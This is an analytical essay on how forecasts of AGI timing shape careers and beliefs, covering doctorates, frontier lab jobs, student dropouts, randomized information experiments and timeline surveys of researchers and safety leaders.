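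Suppose a student thinks AGI is seven times as likely to come early as late, but would have eight times as much impact if it came late, because there would be time for a doctorate. The chances are 7/8 for early and 1/8 for late, so planning for early AGI scores 7/8 × 1 = 0.875 and planning for late AGI scores 1/8 × 8 = 1. The rule therefore favors graduate school, even though the student is 87.5% sure that the degree will come too late.

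Few people could work hard for five years on a plan they expected to fail, and a halfhearted doctorate would not deliver the eightfold gain. The margin is also thin, since with a sixfold gain the long plan would score 0.75 and lose. Nobody can estimate their own influence on the world in 2042 precisely enough to tell a sixfold gain from an eightfold one.

The rule also credits each plan only in the scenario it was made for, a flaw that better estimates would not fix. Suppose the student starts safety work now and would achieve 1 if AGI comes early and, with years more experience, 3 if it comes late. The expected total is 7/8 + 3/8 = 1.25, which is higher than the doctorate's score of 1. A sensible version of the rule would add up what each plan achieves across all the dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a reason to expect such spillovers: work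 aimed at early AGI builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI is late.

A larger problem arises when many people follow the rule at once. If a hundred students share the numbers above, all of them go to graduate school, and nobody works on the scenario they all consider seven times as likely. The field also produces less research in the meantime. The rule wrongly treats each person's impact as fixed, when it falls as others choose the same plan. Suppose that, within each scenario, every doubling of the number of people adds the same benefit, and that this benefit is still eight times as large if AGI is late. Multiplying probability by benefit gives 1 for late AGI and 0.875 for early. Each student acting alone would choose graduate school because 1 is larger, but the best division of the hundred is in proportion to the two numbers, with about 53 people preparing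 for late AGI and 47 for early.

Many people use the same kind of reasoning to give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would warrant. They usually argue that fewer people are prepared for early AGI and that it would be more dangerous. The commenter on doctorates suggested that someone who thought short, medium and long timelines equally likely might do best to split their effort 70%, 15% and 15%.

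Forethought examined the case for betting on short timelines by comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, in 2035 and in 2045. It estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a tiny group is less likely to seize extreme power. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier date to be the better target. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Forethought describes the analysis as rough, but it suggests that the case for betting on the earliest date is weaker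 for students who still need training than for the senior researchers who often make that case.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord rejected the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He proposed that people specialize in different time horizons so that the community as a whole covers them. In his essay, Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on early AGI rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to see. The essay also has a lesson for choosing a research topic. Today's language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it, so a student preparing for AGI in 2035 should be wary of a specialty tied closely to the models and companies of 2026.

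### For and against joining a frontier lab

Short timelines give people who worry about AI reasons both to join a frontier lab and to avoid one. If AGI arrives by 2030, one of today's leading companies will probably build it, and a newcomer has little time to gain influence anywhere else. Employees at these labs see models before the public does and may have some say in how the company trains and tests them. If AGI arrives in 2045, however, other companies may have taken the lead, and years of building trust inside one lab could matter little.

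80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) adds practical advantages of working at one. Safety researchers inside a lab can use stronger models and more computing power, and work alongside the people who would have to adopt their methods. One company's safety policy can also spread to others. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks within about a year.

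Outsiders can reply that much of this work doesn't require a job at a lab. Anyone can download an open model and study its internals, and small models are good enough for some kinds of research. Government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, also hire technical people. This reply is convincing while the labs release most of what they build, but it would weaken if they kept their best models to themselves as AGI approached, when access would matter most.

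The main argument against joining a lab is that most jobs there speed up the arrival of AGI, which the applicant fears. 80,000 Hours applies this to the "overwhelming majority" of roles, including engineering, sales and operations. Each lost month matters more when timelines are shorter. Bringing AGI forward by a month takes away 4% of safety researchers' remaining time if they have two years left, but 0.4% if they have twenty.

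Some defenders answer that one person hardly changes the pace of AI. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours counted about 6,000 authors at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The adviser argued that one more researcher would be an increase of 1/6,000, while a safety-minded person could learn a lot from the job. The comparison is weak because an engineer who trains a frontier model probably affects the pace far more than the average conference author does. 80,000 Hours also doubts the related defense that someone else would take the job anyway. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, and a company that makes someone an offer probably expects better work from them than from the runner-up.

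A better defense is that slower progress isn't always safer. If capabilities research slows while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could use far more hardware and unfold much faster. Safety researchers would then have more years in total but less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones. It is unclear whether this would happen, and people who want a lab's salary have a motive to believe it.

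As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI, with exceptions for people who trust a particular company. It considers many safety and security roles worth taking even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. Expecting AGI soon therefore makes the choice more important but doesn't determine it. Two people who both expect AGI by 2030 can make opposite choices if one is offered a job protecting a model from theft and the other a job making it larger, or if they disagree about the company.

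### How career advice changed as forecasts moved

80,000 Hours became more cautious about working at frontier AI companies in 2024, but not because of timelines. Arden Koehler (2024) attributed the change to events since the first version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* At OpenAI, for example, the board had fired Sam Altman as chief executive but soon had to reinstate him, and several senior safety staff had resigned.

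The change in April 2025 had more to do with timelines. That month, Benjamin Todd published an essay asking whether readers should quit their jobs to work on AI risk. Its summary warned that AI capable of accelerating science and automating skilled jobs could be five years away (Todd, 2025). 80,000 Hours also announced its shift toward AGI that month, while saying that not everyone who wants to maximize their impact should work on AI. The organization called the shift a bet that might fail, and listed different expectations about timelines first among the reasons people might disagree with it.

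By May 2026 Todd was recommending a much faster route. In the interview with Qureshi, he said people could move into work on AI risk within months by reading eleven core texts, taking an introductory course, asking potential employers how to spend the next three months, and completing one project to show for it. This advice is very different from the 2023 defense of a six-year doctorate, but it was also for a different audience, made up partly of people with experience in management, communications or policy, who don't need to become researchers. The field also had more short fellowships by then, which would make a quick move easier whatever the date of AGI.

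Todd's advice for people thinking about pay was more conservative. He saw little sense in telling a college student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because consultants start out so far ahead in pay that plumbers might take many years to catch up. He suggested looking instead for the parts of office work that are hard for AI, such as managing people or handling messy problems. He thought the case for a trade had grown stronger only for people already undecided between a trade and college.

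Forecasts moved back and forth more than the advice did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video early in the year on why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year. By the time he published it, opinion was shifting back toward shorter timelines. Todd's advice in May still allowed for late dates as well as early ones. Advisers have good reason not to follow every change in forecasts, because a career plan that was right in January and wrong in June probably relied too heavily on the forecast.

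### People who changed course

Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, is the best-known student to leave a university over AGI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells her account from a Forbes article of August 2025. Blair feared that she "might not be alive to graduate" and thought human extinction likely in a large majority of scenarios. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

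Blair's reasoning differs from the economists' model, in which AGI makes a skill worthless but the student survives. If Blair was right, a degree in any field would have been useless, and all that mattered was whether she could help prevent the disaster in time. Landymore adds that she had hoped to meet other people interested in making AI safe and was apparently disappointed, so the lack of such peers may have mattered as well as the forecast. Her move is also hard to classify in a count of technical talent, since she gave up a place at a technical university for a safety job that consists of writing.

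Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had helped run the university's AI safety club, made an argument closer to the economists' in Forbes. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six, so every year in college was "one year subtracted from your short career". If full automation were certain to arrive in six years, a student with two years of college left could work for six years without the degree or four with it. The degree would have to make each working year 50% more productive to make up for the lost time, which is a large gain to expect from the second half of a bachelor's degree. The required gain would be much smaller if the possible dates covered a wide range.

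Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, disputed the date. He told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because core problems such as false statements and reasoning errors were unsolved, and he considered extinction far-fetched. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 models had improved enough to complete software tasks that take a professional a full day and to make breakthroughs on famous mathematical puzzles. Marcus's five years run until August 2030, so the question is still open.

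Another objection applies even if Blair and Jurković are right about the dates. As AI improves, employers learn less from take-home tests because an applicant's AI can complete them, so a degree might become more useful as proof of ability in the years before AGI. This matters less to people who leave for a particular organization, since they usually already have a job offer.

Journalists interview students who left school expecting AGI soon, but seldom those who shared that forecast and stayed. Without counting the students who stayed, no one can tell whether the belief makes students more likely to leave. Suppose a university has 1,000 students with short timelines and 10,000 without, and 1% of each group drops out in a year. Ten of the dropouts expect AGI soon, and all ten may sincerely give that as their reason. A reporter could write a persuasive article from their accounts, even though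 students with short timelines were no more likely to leave than anyone else.

Accounts of moves into and out of labs have the same limitation, and the people who write them often give reasons other than a date. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a funder where he had led a team that studied, among other questions, how soon transformative AI would arrive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says the job might be the best way he could help the transition to advanced AI go well "right now". He was drawn mainly by the chance to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, which suited his background in philosophy. "Right now" may partly reflect urgency, but someone with a median forecast of 2045 could have found the same job attractive.

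Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world but was not sure, and he argued that a job there could be worthwhile even if the company wasn't. He accepted that it was already absorbing a worrying share of the people who work on AI safety and that he was adding to the problem. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. Few people explain a job change this carefully, so his account is unlikely to be typical.

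Departures from AI labs mostly concern trust. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic, which became a frontier lab itself. 80,000 Hours connects their departure to differences over safety. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned, citing a lack of support. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver it. Short timelines might have made this harder to tolerate, but a researcher who expected AGI in 2050 would also have had reason to leave.

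People may also hurry to earn money because they fear that AGI will shut latecomers out. That motive is harder to document, since someone who moves for the salary has less reason to publish an explanation than someone who leaves MIT to prevent extinction. One independent safety researcher, commenting on the 80,000 Hours adviser's post about doctorates, said the pay gap with industry had been a big factor in deciding not to do one a few years earlier. The researcher now found it harder to learn rigorous methods and worried about lacking credibility, but still thought the decision was worthwhile. People with short timelines often recommend skipping a doctorate, but the comment did not mention timelines.

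## Experiments that change what people expect of AI

Students who expect AGI soon may also differ from their classmates in ambition, savings and friends. Random assignment makes groups alike on average in these traits and in those nobody thought to measure. If researchers flip a coin for each of 2,000 students to decide who reads a case for AGI by 2030, and fewer readers than non-readers then plan a doctorate, the reading caused the gap, apart from what chance can explain.

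In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major, but some of them might have doubted their choice even without AI.

An experiment can show that timelines affect careers only if the information it gives people changes what they believe, and the new belief changes what they do. Suppose students read a text that makes their median date for AGI four years earlier on average and lowers the share who plan a doctorate by two percentage points. If the text affects their plans only through that date, each year of shorter timelines lowers the share by half a point. But if the text doesn't change the date, unchanged plans aren't evidence that timelines don't matter.

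### Do people believe a date?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people take a risk more seriously when it feels close in time. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. The text described experts who thought machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss and their support for several policies. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes the main results of their paper in *The Journal of Politics*.

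Menon and Zhang compared three groups that read an AI timeline with a date against a group that read no date. Taken together, the three groups were more concerned about technological unemployment, but their views on policy were the same, including their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Only the 2060 date significantly raised that concern, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents who read about AI's rapid progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the change was too small to matter much.

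The comparison with the fourth group combines the effects of two claims, that experts expect AI to replace workers and that they expect it by a certain year. Every version of the text included the first claim, so even the 2060 version may have shortened the timeline of someone who had never thought AI would take their job. The fairest test of the date itself is between the groups that read 2026 and 2060, and there the nearer date had no clear effect. A small effect could still have gone undetected. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, chance alone can produce gaps of five or six percentage points.

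An extreme date may have so little influence because people find it less credible. Suppose someone expects AI to automate their job in 2050 and moves that date partway toward an expert's forecast. A 2026 forecast given 5% weight would move their date by about a year, while a 2030 forecast given 25% weight would move it by five years. Menon and Zhang did not test how much people trusted the experts, and respondents might find the same text more believable in late 2026 than they did in early 2024. The experiment also mainly tested how information changes beliefs. It asked about worry and policy, but not whether respondents would train for a different job.

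### Less confidence, but the same expected salary

News about AI can lower students' confidence without changing the salary they expect. Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, recruited 716 students in the United States through an online platform and told them that the median starting salary for college graduates was $59,600. The students estimated their own chance of earning more than that, the chance for a typical student in their major, and their own starting salary. They then read a short text about ChatGPT based on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In the good-news version, AI was a powerful tool that would make workers more capable. In the bad-news version, it would destroy well-paid jobs that had once looked safe from automation. The students then answered the same questions again. Half of them finished the exercise within about four minutes.

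After the bad news, students' stated chance of beating the median salary fell to an average of 90% of its earlier level, so a student who began at 60% would end at 54%. After the good news, it fell to 96% of its earlier level. Expected salaries barely changed in either group.

Huseynov suggests that students were unsure what news about AI meant for their pay. They may also have come to see their pay as riskier, though not lower. Suppose a student expects to earn $70,000 with a degree, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,000. The chance of earning more than $59,600 is then 76%. If the standard deviation grows to $25,000, the chance falls to 66% even though the expected salary is the same, which gives the student more reason to keep options open.

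The fall in confidence after good news is harder to interpret because every participant read about AI. Without a group that read about something else, the drop could come from the topic or from answering the same question twice. Random assignment supports a causal claim only about the difference between the good-news and bad-news groups, which was about 6% of the original estimate.

Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) reacted about equally to good and bad news, while other students reacted much more strongly to bad news. Huseynov scored these reactions against Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A score of 1 means a revision as large as the rule requires. STEM students scored 0.38 for good news and 0.49 for bad, a gap that chance could explain, and other students scored 0.27 and 0.86. These scores leave out a third of the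 participants, whose estimates moved in the opposite direction from the news. Huseynov also used the magazine's 76% rating for factual accuracy as the probability that its message was right. That sets a demanding standard for a magazine excerpt, because a student who began at 60% and read the bad news would have had to drop to 32% to meet it.

### What price do people put on the risk of replacement?

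Researchers can avoid the problem of disbelief by stating the risk as a fact and measuring how people trade it against pay. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) did this in *Generative AI and Career Choices* with 7,285 Swiss adolescents aged about 15. Swiss pupils choose between an apprenticeship and further general education at that age, so the decision was familiar. The experiment was part of an official survey in early 2025 with a 68% response rate.

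Each respondent chose three times between two hypothetical training programs lasting several years. The jobs at the end of them differed in only four ways:

- Gross monthly pay was 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs.
- AI tools helped with 10%, 40% or 70% of daily tasks.
- The risk that new technology would completely replace the occupation in the next five years was 10%, 30% or 50%.
- Workers either did or did not have continuing education, which meant regular training outside working hours.

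The researchers estimated the weight of each feature from the choices. In their model, a program's value V is the sum of what its features are worth to the person choosing. The chance of choosing program A over program B is e^(V_A)/(e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)), so the two are equally likely to be chosen when their values are equal. The price of a feature is the change in pay that would exactly offset it.

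On average, respondents wanted 853 francs more a month, about 12% of a typical salary, to accept a 20-percentage-point increase in their risk of replacement. A job paying 6,500 francs with a 10% risk was therefore about as attractive as one paying 7,353 francs with a 30% risk. Respondents would give up 639 francs a month for continuing education. They wanted only 113 francs more to use AI in another 20% of their tasks.

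Even this mild dislike of AI seems to come largely from the fear that it will replace people. When the risk of being replaced stayed the same and neither job offered continuing education, respondents would accept 101 francs less for a job with more AI. When the risk rose too, they wanted 117 francs for the extra AI on top of compensation for the risk itself. Respondents liked AI's share of tasks rising from 10% toward 40% but disliked it rising from there toward 70%, perhaps because they thought little skilled work would be left for them. Girls wanted 187 francs to use AI in an additional 20% of tasks, while boys wanted 49. School grades and preferred type of work did not explain this gap.

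The break-even formula for training implies a much larger pay premium than the 12% the adolescents asked for. A 10% chance of replacement over five years corresponds to a hazard of 2.1% a year, and a 30% chance to 7.1%. With a constant hazard and a discount rate of 5%, the riskier job would have to pay about 70% more to be worth as much over a lifetime. The formula ignores retraining, which may explain part of the gap. The study's design may also have lowered the adolescents' figure. The two salaries never differed by more than 1,000 francs, because larger differences had dominated choices in a pilot, so a respondent who wanted an extra 4,900 francs may have made the same choices as one who wanted 1,100.

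Adults seem to want more compensation for the risk than adolescents do. Gschwendt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people aged 25 to 65 wanted 34% of the median wage for the same 20-point increase. If only the years of pay at stake mattered, adolescents should have wanted more than adults. Gschwendt and colleagues point out that adolescents have longer to adjust and have invested less in their existing skills. The two experiments offered different sets of features, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the earlier one also found that its younger participants were less averse to the risk. The ability to retrain may therefore matter more than the length of the career ahead, which would weaken the prediction that short timelines discourage the young most.

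Respondents did not actually give up any francs, and Gschwendt and colleagues say they did not aim to predict career choices. Workers who learn about a real risk may not act on it. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of the US workforce and found that workers who feared losing their job to robots or AI were more likely to plan to retrain or switch occupations. They then told some workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This changed workers' preferences on taxes and government handouts, but not how they intended to protect themselves. Perhaps the workers who worry about automation were already inclined to move, in which case the correlation is a selection effect. The information may also have changed their fears too little to affect their plans.

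### How far corrected beliefs change a college major

Older experiments on college majors are a useful comparison because they gave students facts and tracked their later choices. In *Major Malfunction*, Conlon (2021) gave randomly chosen students at a flagship state university in the United States information about average salaries by field. Many students' earlier guesses had been far off, and the average guess was too low. Students who received the information were nine percentage points more likely to major in a field it covered. Conlon reports this as a 16% increase, which implies a rise from about 56% to 65%.

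The effect was smaller when the information was about jobs rather than salaries. Conlon and Patel (2023), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, studied first-year students at Ohio State University who had not yet declared a major. Students tend to exaggerate how often a major leads to its best-known job. Nationally, 65% of freshmen planning to major in art expected to become artists, but only 17% of art graduates are artists. Conlon and Patel showed half of the students the actual jobs of people who had graduated in the students' two favorite majors. A student who had overestimated the share of graduates in the best-known job by 20 percentage points lowered the estimate of their own chance of getting that job by only about six points.

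Students who saw the figures lowered their stated chance of completing their first-choice major by about three percentage points. The drop was 7.5 points among students who had been too optimistic about a major like psychology, where few graduates get the best-known job and the other jobs pay poorly.

University enrollment records for the next two semesters showed effects in the same direction as students' intentions, but less clearly. The information led students who had been too optimistic to take an estimated 0.29 fewer classes in their favorite subject, and those who had been too pessimistic to take 0.22 more, but chance could explain either result on its own. The difference between the two, about half a class or a fifth of the usual number, was only weakly significant.

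Facts about employment may influence students' choice of major more than facts about pay. In *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, Ersoy and Speer (2022) gave freshmen at Loyola Marymount University seven sets of facts about majors in random order, and after each set asked how likely they were to choose each major. Students changed their answers when they revised their estimated chances of finding work, but not when they revised their expected earnings. About a third had already been certain of their major, and the facts generally did not sway them. If students treat news about AI the same way, a forecast that junior jobs will vanish should affect their choices more than a forecast that pay will fall.

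A forecast of AGI will probably change students' choices of major less than these facts about graduates' earnings did, because students can dismiss a prediction more easily than earnings records. The facts also made some majors look better than others, whereas a forecast that AI will do nearly all work makes every major look worse.

### Trials registered in 2026

None of these experiments changed people's timelines and then followed their careers. The closest may be *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a trial that Fossett registered with colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northwestern. It studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, using random assignment within an online survey. The team has kept the design, sample size and outcomes out of the public registry so that participants don't learn about them before the trial ends. The trial was due to finish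 on September 30, 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

A trial linked to student records will take much longer. In *Adapting to AI* (2026), Chuan and three coauthors plan to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university and follow them until 2036. About half will explore a ranking of occupations by their exposure to generative AI and talk to a chatbot about it. The others will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and talk to a chatbot that gives general career advice. Both groups will think about careers, but only the first will learn about AI. The researchers will compare the courses the students take, the majors they declare, whether they graduate and what jobs they get.

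Even 3,000 students may be too few to detect a small effect. The registration lists the smallest detectable effect as 0.072 standard deviations, which is 3.6 percentage points for a choice that half of the students make. A simple comparison of two groups of 1,500 would detect an effect that small only about half the time. The effect would have to be about five points for the customary 80% chance of detection, although adjusting for students' earlier choices would lower that threshold. The experiment would clearly detect an effect on actual majors as large as the one in Conlon's salary experiment, but it could easily miss a three-point shift like the average change in intentions at Ohio State.

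Information about AI usually changes more than one belief, a problem that two European trials address. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen and three colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to invite over 100,000 people in Denmark who had recently finished high school or were about to. Participants are randomly assigned to read either that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities or that it may worsen them. A separate random draw decides who also learns how many tasks AI can already do in the two fields they are considering. Someone choosing between gardening and economics, for instance, may learn that gardening is less exposed than they thought. Because the draws are independent, the researchers can separate the effect of general pessimism about AI from the effect of facts about a particular field. They also ask what participants expect by 2030, and may link the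 answers to records of applications and enrollment.

In *Career Choices under Incomplete Information*, Lorenz and Meyer (2026) examine whether a weak job market, rather than AI, explains changes in students' career plans. They give one group of German students information about demand for workers in their field, a second group information about AI exposure, and a third group both. A fourth group answers questions about recent coursework instead. If AI information changes plans even among students who also know the current demand, a shortage of jobs today can't be the whole explanation. They expect between 1,000 and 3,000 students to finish the survey, and plan to link the answers to later employment records.

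*AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* (Huang, Mao and Shi, 2026) describes a trial in China that assigns whole classrooms to each group, so that pupils don't pass the information on to classmates in the other group. The researchers expect about 1,500 pupils in 40 classrooms. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so if differences between classrooms account for 5% of the variation in answers, the sample provides about as much information as 530 pupils chosen independently. The trial measures the majors that pupils intend to choose, not the ones in which they enroll.

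The registrations for the student-record trial and for the Danish, German and Chinese trials list no results. Yang, Zhu and Zhu (2023), in *AI and Labour Market Expectations*, planned to show 2,160 vocational students videos about language models or an unrelated subject and to track the internships and jobs they took. They finished collecting data in June 2024, but their registry entry still listed no paper when they updated it in December 2025. If trials that find nothing are less likely to be published, the published ones will exaggerate how easily information changes careers.

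The student-record, Danish, German and Chinese trials also deal mainly with which occupations AI affects, not with when AGI will arrive. If participants in one of them changed fields, that would not by itself show that they were responding to short timelines.

### Would AI researchers respond in the same way?

The experiments with published results recruited members of the public, workers, college students and 15-year-olds. None recruited AI researchers as a group, and the trials that have published only their designs so far will add only students. Researchers might respond less to a new forecast because they have already heard the arguments and hold firmer views, like the freshmen who were certain of their major. They might also respond more, because a researcher with an offer from a frontier lab can act on a changed belief within weeks, while a 15-year-old has years of training ahead.

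An experiment on researchers would be hard to run. If half of them make a given choice, detecting a change of five percentage points in that share takes about 3,000 people, far more than the number of machine learning doctoral students at any one university. Many universities would have to take part, and because their students talk to each other online, a striking forecast given to half of them could soon reach the rest.

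## Surveys of what researchers in different jobs expect

The experiments left out AI researchers and safety specialists, but surveys have covered both groups, and the timelines respondents give differ widely by job. Some of that difference comes from the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by decades.

### AI researchers in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. The combined forecasts of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would arrive by 2047. On a separate question, the combined forecasts of 774 respondents gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labor",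 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2116. Both definitions concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone puts it to use.

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should happen at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart, though they also found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Before answering, people who got the question about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt AI, though they were told not to.

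The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. The others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% chance came 17 years away (about 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 gives both formats equal weight.

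In 2022, researchers' forecasts were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labor. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the year before the survey, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey covered two of the six conferences and journals, but adding the other four did not notably change the results.

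Some of these forecasts are already out of date. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but AI was making breakthroughs on famous open problems in less than three years. The 2023 dates are therefore a poor guide to what the same researchers expect now.

### Safety leaders in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leading figures in work on the risks of human extinction and similar catastrophes. In February 2026 its organizers asked attendees by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The organizers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. As in the 2023 survey, the question was when this automation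 would be feasible, whether or not it had been adopted.

The median answer was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range ran from 2027 to 2045. Among the attendees, 22% gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73% did so by the end of 2035. The 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance had a median of 2030. Several said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

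These dates are 14 years earlier than the 2047 forecast by AI researchers, but half of that gap may come from the format of the question. The summit's organizers asked for a year, and AI researchers who answered in that format gave about 2040. Automating 90% of roles is also easier than doing every task.

The median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Attendees with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Two people who both expect AGI in 2033 could therefore disagree greatly about whether the world needs more safety researchers.

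Attendees also rated whether their community should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI taking over, the main concern of alignment research, averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer.

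That split is some of the most direct evidence that timelines and priorities are linked within the safety field, but it is hard to interpret. People who expect AGI later may think that companies will have time to solve the problem, or that the problem already gets enough resources. Some attendees may have assumed that more resources for one problem meant fewer for another, while others voted to expand nearly everything. Attendees were also judging what the community should do, which could differ from what they would work on themselves.

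Despite expecting short timelines, this group did not make technical work a priority. When attendees chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy were among the most popular choices. Attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent was holding the field back more than a lack of money, but one complained that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programs for the labs.

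The main objection to the survey was that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for views they already shared. One critic described a loop in which organizers invite people from a cluster of like-minded groups, give them memos by the cluster's most prominent members, poll them, and report that leaders in the field agree. The critic guessed the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another critic listed groups the survey might underrepresent, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the groups on that list were decently represented.

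An organizer accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. This reply is a better defense of the survey's ranking of priorities than of its AGI dates. As another reader pointed out, people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so we would expect an early median from such a group even if every invitation had been fair.

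### A forecasting panel and the staff of a frontier lab

A broader panel surveyed two months later gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers collected from April 20 to May 11, 2026, from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

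The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

These medians leave out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. When that is included, the experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. Forecasting what a panel will agree on also differs from forecasting AGI itself, since panelists might take years to accept that a system qualifies. After launching the panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving this kind of question.

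| Who answered | When | Event | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Fall 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Fall 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
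| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for panel experts | 2047 |

Definitions probably don't explain the whole 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the panel experts. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which the safety leaders thought would take longest, though it is stricter in covering every non-physical occupation. The experts may also have been underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

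People at a frontier lab expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Someone who expects this within four years is close to having short timelines, although neither question gives a date for AGI.

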